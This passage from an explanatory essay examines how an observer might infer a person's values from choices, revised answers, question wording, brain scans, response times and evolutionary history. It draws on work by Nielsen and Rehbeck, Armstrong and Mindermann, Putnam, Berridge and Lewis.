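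3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the choices they had made. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

One randomly selected decision determined each participant's payment, so adopting a rule could cost them money. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A", to find out how many people would accept any rule they were shown.

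On average, about 85% of participants adopted each real rule and about 10% adopted its opposite. Yet people who had adopted a rule were no better at following it. They later broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. The remaining 3% were mixtures, such as changing the choices but still breaking the rule. The results varied a lot between rules. The last two columns of the table give the share of conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit the rule, with the number of conflicts in brackets.

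| Rule | Adopted it | Changed choices to fit it | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you did not pick changes nothing | 83% | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
| If asked again, choose the same | 85% | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
| Ignore a part that two lotteries share, whatever it is | 82% | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
| Mixing two lotteries with a third does not change which is better | 83% | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
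| Take the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 90% | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they are cautious about the conflicts that people left alone. Some participants may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for each rule and 40% at the last, although this difference could be due to chance. People can also reasonably accept a rule in general and make an exception to it, just as someone who believes in keeping promises can break one to take a friend to hospital.

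A revision shows what someone prefers when they see the rule and their choices together, but not that they preferred it all along. One participant said the choices they had switched were the ones they had found hardest to make. They may have had no firm preference between those lotteries and been glad to use a rule to decide.

### Pressure to look consistent

People may also revise their choices because they do not want an experimenter to think them muddled. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit this by using neutral language and making it just as acceptable to drop the rule. The opposite rules are a further check, since hardly anyone could have a good reason to change their choices to fit one. Even so, participants who had adopted an opposite rule changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts. The comparison with 47% is rough, because people who adopt such a rule may be unusually confused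 or compliant, but it suggests that a good part of the revision is conformity.

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a follow-up with 500 people online, testing only the independence axiom, the rule about mixing lotteries. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% as well, so conformity could explain all of the changes in the axiom's favour. Those who changed their choices to fit the axiom first clicked after 28 seconds, while those who dropped it took 41. The quicker responses may indicate a strong preference for the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, but someone who was deferring to the rule would probably respond quickly too. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, whereas those with above-average scores did both about equally often.

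In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the axiom about removing an option. These two have the largest gaps between the last two columns of the table. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, leaving a choice unchanged is weak evidence that a person stands by it.

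Herweg and colleagues raised a different concern, which is that the original experiment gave people no reason to reject an axiom. Placing each rule alongside an absurd one may have made it look better, and displaying each lottery separately hid what a person might regret. They therefore removed the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and used lotteries in which the same random draw decided both prizes:

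| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the rule that most people endorse. Both give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. However, someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other choice would have paid €30. Suppose that regret grows with the square of the amount missed. The expected regret from taking the first lottery is

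0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 195,

and from taking the second it is

0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122.

A person who hates missing out could sensibly take the second. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people did so.

Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people on four rules and let them revise everything, whether or not there was a conflict. Endorsement ranged from 83% for taking the lottery with better chances to 40% for ignoring the part that two lotteries share. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fell clearly into either group were intentional.

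This figure does not measure how often people break the axioms on purpose in everyday life, because the researchers picked lotteries that gave people a reason to. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% has a similar limitation. Some people may also have rejected a rule because they misunderstood it. But the experiment does show that reconsidering need not make people more consistent when they see some merit in their first choice. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had already found a hint of this. They let 596 students reconsider hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and the new choices were on average more consistent with every axiom except one, which had to do with regret.

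### Answers that depend on the question

Most reports are answers to a single question, and a small change in how the question is asked can change the answer. Experiments that let people reconsider their answers at least give them time to think.

In a survey that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950, interviewers asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. The order of the questions made a large difference:

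| Share answering yes | Communist journalists first | American journalists first |
|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists in the United States | 36% | 73% |
| American journalists in the Soviet Union | 66% | 90% |

A likely explanation is that people who had just demanded freedom for their own journalists felt bound to grant it to the other side. If the groups asked in each order were otherwise alike, and hearing about American journalists first never turned a yes into a no, then 36% of people would have supported freedom for communist journalists in either order and 27% would have opposed it. The answers of the other 37% would have depended on which question came first.

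The method of answering can matter as much as the order. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between a bet that was likely to win and a bet with a larger prize, and later name a price for each. Many people chose the likely bet but put a higher price on the other. For example, someone might prefer an 80% chance of $5 to a 10% chance of $40, yet ask for more money to sell the second. Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation is that a person naming a price probably starts with the amount they could win and does not come down far enough, whereas someone choosing between the bets pays more attention to the odds.

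Anchoring has a similar effect on stated prices. If the price you say you would pay moves with the last digits of your social security number, you partly made it up when the researcher asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, so asking whether the number influenced you will not reliably correct the answer. They conclude that an observer cannot simply adopt a person's own view of their values and mistakes, because that view would have been different if the person had a different history or had been asked in a different way.

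### Misreported values and values that did not exist

A person who gives unstable answers may have a settled value and misreport it, or may have had no value on the matter until someone asked.

In the case of the journalists, many Americans may already have believed that the two countries should follow the same rule, and simply forgotten about it when the question about communists came first. If so, 73% is closer to the truth. Or they may have firmly wanted to keep communist journalists out, and said otherwise only because they had just committed themselves to press freedom and did not want to seem unfair. Then 36% is closer. Or they may have cared about both press freedom and national security but never decided which mattered more in a case like this. Then neither figure is the true one, because many of the people whose answers depended on the order of the questions had not yet formed a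 view to report.

An observer can try to tell these apart by removing the causes of misreporting. If the problem is embarrassment, anonymous answers should differ from face-to-face ones and depend less on the order of the questions. If people had overlooked something, they should settle on the same answer once they have seen both questions side by side. If their answers still depend on which question they saw first, they more likely had no settled view.

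Asking the same people again a month later may not show what they valued at first, because answering a question can create a value. Suppose that someone who has never thought about their funeral fills in a form and ticks "cremation". They tell their family, grow used to the idea, and would now be upset to learn that the family planned a burial. Their answer was close to arbitrary when they gave it, but they now care about it. Their family should respect that preference, but a biographer should not use it to explain why the person avoided the churchyard ten years earlier.

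This gives some power to whoever writes the questions. A pollster who wanted Americans to support freedom for communist journalists could have asked about American journalists first, and some who said yes might have kept that view.

### Which reports deserve weight

A report deserves more weight when the speaker understands the options, has nothing to gain by distorting the answer, and has faced the choice before. Nora has eaten many biscuits and knows how she feels afterwards, so her view of them deserves more weight than her view of lotteries over coloured circles. Reports about particular cases are generally more reliable than endorsements of general rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants adopted the rule of taking the lottery with better chances more often than any other, yet they were least willing to change their choices to follow it.

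To find out whether a report is stable, an interviewer should ask for it in several ways. They can reverse the order of the questions, ask for a choice as well as a price, and ask both before and after the event. If they offer an argument for one side, they should also offer the best reply. They can also include a question to which "yes" would be absurd, since people who say yes to it are probably agreeing to everything.

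If the answers agree, the person probably has a settled view, although every version of the question may share a fault. For example, people may overstate how much they value honesty however we ask. If the answers disagree, we should not pick the wording that gives the answer we expected, and averaging the answers is not much better. Suppose the traveller calls the round trip well worth $150 when we ask about the views first, and a waste when we ask about the money first. We can conclude that the traveller cares about both. If they would pay $20 for the views but not $500, however we ask, we can also conclude that their limit is somewhere in between. Asking for an exact figure may just lead them to invent one.

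## Looking at how the behaviour is produced

Two people can act alike for different reasons. If both drop a coin into a busker's hat, one may love the music and the other may want to impress a companion. An observer who could see how each decided might learn their reasons, even if neither would say. Most of the evidence about how a person decided comes from the brain, how long the choice took, and the history that shaped the person.

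### Alice's two programs

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has to call or fold against Bob. Either decision ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. Both players can use the five cards on the table: the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. The 45 cards Alice can't see make 990 possible pairs, so judging by the cards alone there is a 1 in 990 chance that he does, but he has been playing very confidently.

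Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and expects to win it. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. Suppose that Bob's manner suggests to Alice that she has only a 30% chance of winning:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the table | Bob's behaviour |
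| Estimate in this hand | 989/990 ≈ 99.9% | 30% |
| Rule | Call if the chance is above 50% | Call if the chance is below 50% |
| Decision | Call | Call |

An observer who sees only that Alice called can't tell which program she is following, but one who can read the program can see that she wants money in the first case and Bob in the second.

The programs would play some other hands differently. If Alice had the same cards but Bob looked nervous, the first would call and the second would fold. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that we could probably learn what a human Alice wants by watching how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that we would be relying on normative assumptions that people share. Without them, we could not use her behaviour to rule out that she wants Bob but always acts as if she wants money.

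Reading the program would not always show what Alice wants either. The first program calculates a number from the cards and calls if the number is above 50%. Alice wants to win if that number is her estimate of her chance of winning, but if it is her estimate of her chance of losing, she wants to lose and is badly wrong about which hands lose. The calculation is the same in both cases, and only the name of the number differs. A brain has no such names written in it, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that inspecting even a program helps only if the names in it mean what they seem to mean.

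### Spartans who feel pain

Logical behaviourists would have rejected this approach. On the strongest version of their view, any statement about someone's mind can be translated into statements about what that person does or would do. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argued that this view confuses causes with their effects. When doctors discovered that a virus causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. "Polio" had always meant whatever normally causes the symptoms. Putnam thought that pain similarly causes wincing and groaning, and cannot be defined as a pattern of such behaviour.

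To support this, Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They feel and dislike pain as much as we do, but think it important not to show it. If asked, they will say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't even admit to knowing what the word "pain" means. They behave like people who have never felt pain, yet one of them may be thinking that another minute of the pain would make them scream and disgrace their family.

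A behaviourist could object that nobody could check such a story. Putnam replied that we could examine the super-super-spartans' brains. He imagined scientists discovering waves from human brains and a simple way to decode them into the person's unspoken thoughts. If the same method turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent English complaints about pain, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Putnam accepted that further evidence could overturn this conclusion. For example, a second kind of wave might decode into gloating about how the first kind had fooled the scientists.

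Putnam's super-super-spartans are in pain and want it to stop, but they want even more to hide it. He added in a note that a preference doesn't determine behaviour on its own either.

This is a strong argument against defining values by behaviour, but it helps less with finding out what someone values. The imaginary waves are convincing because they are a kind of speech, which we already know how to interpret, but real brain recordings do not come out as English sentences.

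### Three levels of access

Armstrong distinguishes three things an observer might know about an agent. In Alice's case, they are:

| Level | What the observer knows |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Which hands Alice calls and which she folds |
| Internal structure | One part of her turns the cards into a number, and another part compares the number with 50% |
| Labelled structure | The number is her belief about winning, and the comparison reflects her desire to win |

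Knowing everything at one level is not enough to work out the next. Many different structures produce the same behaviour, since we can always add calculations that don't affect it. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing between these structures, because it removes the useless calculations.

He doesn't think it works for the labels. Suppose an agent has two parts that both receive information from the senses and feed into a third part, which selects an action. We could label the first part "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and the diagram would look the same. We could also treat the first two parts as merely passing information along and count everything else as the part that selects actions. This last labelling is simpler, because we don't have to say where the boundaries are, but it amounts to the degenerate account on which Nora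 wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.

To choose between labellings, we need to know more about what beliefs and preferences are like. Armstrong suggests that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs. If Nora reads on the packet that a biscuit contains nuts, she will believe it immediately, but her taste for biscuits may take years to change. The rule has exceptions, since people can hold a religious belief all their lives or stop liking ice cream after one bad mouthful. It is still useful for comparing large parts of a mind, though not for classifying a single state.

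Another way to choose labels is to see what a part responds to. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans can help, because to some extent they show how a brain handles particular concepts or images. If some pattern in Alice's brain appeared whenever she held a winning hand and disappeared whenever she held a losing one, it would be natural to call it a belief that she will win. This assumes that her beliefs are mostly true, which is reasonable for a good poker player. But we would have to give up that assumption to believe in an Alice who is always wrong about which hands lose.

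### Whether preferences are part of the mechanism

A commenter objected that Armstrong's third level assumes that preferences are somewhere inside the agent. An agent's program might have many parts, none of which corresponds to a preference, and "preferences" might be the result of a calculation that onlookers perform on all the parts together. Someone searching the program for preferences would then never find them, however good their tools were.

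Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, and that people interpret each other in the same way. He added that a programmer could label the parts of the robot's program, but that somebody else's labels might be clearer or more useful. He thought preferences could still turn out to be a natural way of dividing up the robot once we work out what we mean by the word.

This concedes most of the objection, but an observer may still be able to identify a person's preferences. Another commenter described a factory worker who sometimes announces that a machine is "flooping" and hits it. A colleague who watches for long enough will learn to recognise flooping. Usually the machine makes a certain noise, a belt is loose and a gear has slipped. None of these is flooping by itself, and there are borderline cases, but the worker and the colleague can agree about whether the machine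 is flooping now. Preferences may be like this. We would then need to look at many features of a person at once, and would sometimes find no clear answer.

People constantly imagine real or hypothetical situations and judge some of the actions or results in them to be better than others. Armstrong proposes treating each of these judgements as a small piece of a preference and building up the person's preferences from the pieces. According to *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, statements and feelings such as regret are indirect evidence of these judgements. Looking directly at the person's mental model reveals more, because two people who behave identically can have different models.

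A critic of the proposal asked how we would know that a judgement belongs to the person whose brain contains it. When Alice thinks about how pleased Bob would be to win, her brain in some way represents winning as good for Bob. Someone examining her brain would need to distinguish this from Alice's own view. The critic also expected most neuroscientists to say that they could not find such judgements in a brain now or within ten years, and Armstrong conceded that this use of neuroscience was currently mostly science fiction. Even so, the critic thought this approach was the most promising way to learn what people value.

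### Why Miriam wants a vaccine

A mechanism could also show which values depend on which others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts and represents them in a model of the person's causal beliefs. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. A utility function can record how much she wants the vaccine and how much she wants to avoid flu, but not that she wants the first because of the second.

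In the model, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is the difference that o makes to how well the person expects things to go in that respect. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes that the vaccine would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. Its impact is then

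(0.05 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = −5 + 20 = 15.

If she also minds the injection a little, so that r is −2, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her overall.

Now suppose that her neighbour has no fear of flu but takes pride in being vaccinated, with r = 13 and no impacts. Both will get the vaccine and go to equal trouble for it. If both learn that they are already immune, the vaccine will be worth −2 to Miriam and still 13 to her neighbour.

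De Font-Reaulx is mainly interested in predicting values that nobody has observed. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten the cousin's health. The same reasoning applies to disasters that have never happened. A method that relies only on past behaviour would have no evidence to use in such cases.

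The model describes well the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. However, an observer still has to find out what is in Miriam's model. Her choice could come from a strong fear of flu and modest faith in vaccines, or from a mild fear and great faith, much as Ann's and Bob's bets fit different beliefs about rain. De Font-Reaulx also asks, but does not answer, what a helper should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because they think it is harmless. Under this model, the helper can at least say that the mistake is in the smoker's belief, and that their concern for their health has not changed.

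### Predicting choices from the brain

De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience as overwhelming support for the idea that people calculate expected value. Good evidence links some brain activity to how much people want things, but it is harder to say exactly what that activity represents.

*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel, 2014) tests whether an observer can predict people's choices from how their brains respond when they are not choosing. The researchers recorded responses to various items, worked out how those responses related to choices, and used that relationship to predict choices between other items and choices by other groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method is feasible. An observer might therefore learn something about what Nora would choose by recording how her brain responds to pictures of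 fruit and biscuits, without offering her either.

Other experiments record brain activity shortly before a choice. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), participants lay in a scanner and looked at crowdfunding projects. They saw a picture of each project for two seconds and read a description for six, then had four seconds to decide whether to fund it. Two regions, the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active during those first eight seconds when the participant went on to fund the project.

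A third experiment, reported in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021), tested whether any brain activity reflects how much people want a whole bundle of goods, rather than how much of each good it contains. People chose between bundles containing different amounts of two milkshakes. The researchers used these choices to find sets of bundles that each person liked equally, such as a lot of the first milkshake with a little of the second, or the reverse. Activity in the ventral striatum, the midbrain and the orbitofrontal cortex was higher for bundles the person preferred and about the same for bundles they liked equally. This is what we would expect if the activity represented something like utility.

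But when the same researchers asked people to bid for the bundles instead of choosing between them, the bids were associated with activity in other regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum. The bids matched the choices on which bundles were better, so the difference in brain activity doesn't mean that people wanted different things. Because the regions involved varied with the task, an observer can't find out how much someone wants a milkshake by looking at just one part of the brain.

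Brain activity can also predict people's choices less well than their own reports do. In *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* (2020), people reported their impressions of faces and later chose partners at a speed-dating event. Their reports predicted whom they chose, but activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum did not, either alone or together with the reports. A larger experiment might have detected a weak relationship between this activity and their choices.

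Even a reliable signal is ambiguous if it has several causes. Suppose a brain region is active 80% of the time when people want what they see, and 40% of the time when they don't. If there is a 50% chance that Nora wants the biscuit in front of her, seeing the region become active raises that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%. There is still a 33% chance that she doesn't want it and the region is active for another reason, such as surprise or a strong smell.

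These experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about values. Researchers usually identify a "value" signal in the brain by finding activity that matches people's choices, so the label comes from behaviour. Suppose we calibrated a scanner on Nora's choices and found that a certain pattern goes with accepting biscuits. Even if we could then predict perfectly whether she will take the next one, the scan would not show whether taking it is a mistake, because we calibrated the scanner on choices that include the same mistake, if it is one. We could calibrate it on what Nora says she wants, or on how much she enjoys things, but we would first have to decide which of these to trust.

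### How long a choice takes

Response times are much cheaper to record than brain activity. People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. In 2021 the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved that response times can therefore reveal preferences that noisy choices alone do not.

Suppose that Nora picks fruit 60% of the time and biscuits 40% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that she likes fruit better, but this depends on what her noise is like. Say that the difference in appeal between the two varies from day to day. On 60% of days, fruit is ahead by 1, and on the other 40%, biscuits are ahead by 3. The average difference is

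0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so on average she prefers biscuits, although she picks them less often. The noisy-choice rule excludes cases like this by assuming a particular shape for the noise.

With response times, an observer doesn't need to know the shape. Fruit is better for Nora on average if, for every time limit t,

share of all choices that are fruit and take at most t ≥ share that are biscuits and take at most t.

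If bigger differences lead to faster choices, the choices made within a given time are those in which the difference exceeded a certain size. The condition therefore means that differences above that size favour fruit at least as often as they favour biscuits. If this is true for every size, the average difference can't favour biscuits.

In the example, Nora would choose biscuits faster than fruit, say in one second rather than two. A limit of one second would then include all of her biscuit choices, which are 40% of the total, and none of her fruit choices, so the condition would fail and the observer shouldn't conclude that she prefers fruit. If the times for both foods were distributed in the same way, fruit would outnumber biscuits by 60 to 40 at every limit, and the observer could conclude that she prefers fruit.

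Using response times improves on counting choices, but it relies on two assumptions about what produces those choices. The first is that only the difference in appeal affects speed. If Nora reaches for biscuits out of habit, she will do it quickly, and the method will count her habit as a strong preference. The second is that the average difference is what she really values, which would be false if a temptation pulled her in the same direction every time. Response times also can't rule out that Nora always tends to pick what she values less, because reversing every difference changes neither its size nor the response time.

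### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that although we ordinarily want what we like, wanting and liking can occur one without the other. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react similarly. Berridge used these reactions to measure liking, and measured wanting by how readily an animal approached food or worked for it.

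When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But if someone put sugar in their mouths, they still licked their lips as much as before. In other experiments, increasing the effect of dopamine made animals work harder for sweet rewards without any sign that they liked them more. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that something similar happens in addiction, where a person may crave a drug intensely but no longer enjoy it much.

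An observer who judged the first group of rats by their choices would conclude that food was worthless to them, but their reactions to sugar suggest it was not. This assumes that lip-licking is a sign of pleasure, which is plausible because babies react similarly.

The distinction might also help with the traveller, who refuses the $150 package but keeps buying the same rides one at a time. If a waiting taxi greatly increased the traveller's craving but not their enjoyment of the ride, that would be some evidence of temptation.

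Measuring how much someone craves or enjoys a thing would not settle whether they value it, because people can value things they neither crave nor enjoy. Someone who nurses a dying parent may enjoy none of it and feel no pull towards the bedside, but still care about it more than anything else. Berridge separates the kind of wanting he studies from a considered desire for a goal. The experiments therefore let an observer measure craving and enjoyment as well as choice, but there is good reason not to treat either as a person's values.

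### The case for mindless economics

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in the 2000s that none of this is relevant to economics. An economic model describes what people choose under different circumstances, such as when prices change. It doesn't describe the brain, so in their view no discovery about the brain could refute it. An economist has no reason to prefer one theory of someone's mind over another if both predict the same choices, and if the predictions differ, the economist can observe what the person chooses. They also held that economists use "welfare" to mean what people would choose, and that making people happier is a therapist's job.

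One reply is that data on choices may be missing or too limited for the usual methods, and Smith and colleagues point out that their method is potentially useful in those cases. Cleaner air, for example, isn't sold in shops, so nobody can observe people buying it. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept this reply, since brain activity would then be one more way to predict choices, like age or income.

A second reply is that economists advise governments, and a government that wants to help people save for retirement needs to know whether those who don't save lack willpower or prefer to spend the money now. Defining welfare as what people choose removes this question from economics, but the government still has to answer it.

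Gul and Pesendorfer are probably right that economists can explain prices without a theory of minds. But their argument does not apply to someone who wants to know what Alice values, because two theories can predict all the same choices and still differ on whether she would be pleased to win.

### What behaviour was selected for

We can also learn about a mechanism from how it came to exist. People like sweet food at least partly because sugar was a valuable source of energy for our ancestors. This makes it more plausible that Nora is strongly tempted by a biscuit within reach than that she hates sweet things and eats them by mistake. Evolutionary history is therefore evidence about what people are likely to want.

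Structure does not show what a brain state is about, and evolutionary history may not settle it either. On one view, a brain state is about whatever it was selected to respond to. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses a standard difficulty for this view, using a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that flies past, including a metal ball. Snapping at the ball is a mistake if the frog wants a fly, but not if it just wants small dark moving things. The frog's ancestors survived because what they caught was a fly, but also because it was food and because eating it helped them to reproduce, so their history fits several descriptions of what the frog wants.

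Daniel Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, holds that there may be no fact about exactly what such a frog is thinking, and Petersen is sympathetic to this view. The more ways an animal can sense and adjust to its surroundings, the fewer interpretations fit its behaviour. A frog that moved to another pond when people kept throwing it metal balls would more plausibly be after flies. Humans have many senses and learn constantly, so we can usually say much more precisely what they want.

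People's values can be quite different from what their traits were selected for. Evolution favoured people who enjoyed sex and cared for the young, because they had more children. But people who use contraception get the enjoyment without the children, and parents can love an adopted child as much as any other. Petersen concludes that nature designed us, imperfectly, to reproduce, but that what we find rewarding points at least as well to a goal like happiness. Some theories explain biases as ways of thinking that were efficient in our ancestors' surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann say these theories could tell us a lot about how people plan, but that inferring values from them would require assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

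Learning within a lifetime raises a similar problem. In Petersen's example, the chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win. It will sacrifice the queen when that leads to a win, so it still values the queen only as a means. With people, it is often less clear whether something is valued as a means or as an end. Petersen considers Ebenezer Scrooge, who hoards money until the ghosts visit him and then devotes himself to spreading good cheer. He may have given up one ultimate goal for another, or he may always have wanted to be happy and discovered that he had been going about it badly.

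People can also come to value a means for its own sake. Suppose someone takes up running to lose weight and is still running ten years later. Wanting to lose weight explains why they started, but they may now run for a different reason. If they learn that running no longer affects their weight and are relieved to be able to stop, running was still a means to them. If they go out the next morning as usual and would be miserable if an injury kept them at home, they probably now value running itself.

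## Weighing the evidence in a particular case

Suppose the traveller comes home from the loop, adds up the fares and feels foolish. Most people would take this as a sign that the traveller was confused. An observer who can say how likely such regret would be under each account of the traveller can use probability theory to work out how strong a sign it is.

### What the traveller's regret is worth

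Suppose the observer considers only two explanations and initially thinks them equally likely. Either the traveller was confused and would rather have kept the $150, or the traveller loves round trips. Both explanations predict the three rides, so the rides don't change the odds, and neither would a hundred more loops.

Now add the regret. For illustration, suppose that a confused traveller has a 0.8 chance of regretting the trip, and that a lover of round trips has a 0.1 chance, perhaps because it might rain. Then

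P(confused, given regret) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

The result depends entirely on the ratio between the two chances:

| Chance of regret if confused | Chance of regret if the traveller loves round trips | Probability of "confused" after regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |

An observer who used the last row would think that people mostly regret getting what they value. This is absurd, but ruling it out relies on a normative assumption about regret, like the one that lets us trust Nora's reports.

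One can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the traveller's complaint to a friend and later gloomy diary entry were independent signs of regret, together they would multiply the odds by 8 × 8 = 64 and raise the probability of "confused" to 98%. If both came from one bad mood, the diary entry would add almost nothing. Similarly, a brain scan that researchers have calibrated on people's reports is not independent of those reports.

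### Karl

Philosophers have asked what could justify such assumptions. Lewis (1974) imagines in *Radical Interpretation* that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his brain is doing, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. We have to work out from this what he believes and desires, and what his words mean.

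This is much more than Karl's policy. Lewis is not asking how an investigator could do the job in practice, but how the physical facts settle the others. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings, and proposes six principles that connect the two kinds of fact:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing.
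- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- Truthfulness: Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the people he talks to to do the same.
- Generativity: the meanings of Karl's sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
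- Triangle: Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis takes these principles from what he calls our common-sense theory of persons, a collection of platitudes that everyone knows. He thinks this theory defines the words "belief" and "desire", so a state of Karl's counts as a desire only if it behaves roughly as desires do in the theory. On this view, the assumption that regret usually follows a disappointed wish could be part of what we mean by a wish, which would explain why we need no experiment to justify it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we need some assumptions of this kind, and Lewis's proposal may explain where they come from.

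The philosopher Donald Davidson had already made charity central to a narrower problem, that of working out what Karl means and believes from the sentences he takes to be true. An interpreter needs to know something about each to work out the other. If Karl says "it's raining" under a clear sky, he may have a false belief, or "raining" may mean something else in his language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence means finding Karl's beliefs consistent with each other, and correspondence means assuming that he is responding to the same things around him as the interpreter would. Davidson also hopes to find Karl "a lover of the good", a phrase Lewis quotes.

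A crude principle of charity would attribute all our opinions to Karl. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences between Karl's life and ours. The same way of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Likewise, the same basic values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. The match is only rough because training can also change people's values; Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

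This helps with Ann and Bob, who make the same bets on the weather although Ann thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 and Bob thinks 0.1. We cannot use rationalisation to tell them apart, since each chooses the best bet given their own beliefs and values. But suppose we learn that a gambler who bets as they do has just read a reliable forecast giving a 50% chance of rain. Charity then favours attributing Ann's beliefs to the gambler, and from these and the bets we can work out how much the gambler cares about money in each kind of weather.

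### Nora again

We can try the principles on Nora, who eats her colleague's biscuit, orders fruit and helps her friend move house. Suppose the interpreter thinks people should decline biscuits, buy fruit and help their friends. A crude way to apply the two main principles is to count, for each account of Nora, how many of her actions serve the desires it attributes to her and how many of those desires the interpreter shares.

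| Account of Nora | Rationalisation: actions that serve her desires | Charity: desires the interpreter shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Greedy | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ignores values | 3 of 3, because she is indifferent | None |
| Anti-greedy | None | 1 of 3 |
| Mirror image | 1 of 3 | None |

The mirror image, which no measure of simplicity could exclude, does badly on both counts. But the sensible and greedy accounts each score five out of six. The greedy account makes Nora more rational and the sensible account makes her more like the interpreter, but Lewis does not say how much weight each principle should get. The principle of truthfulness can decide between them if Nora says that she would rather have turned the biscuit down.

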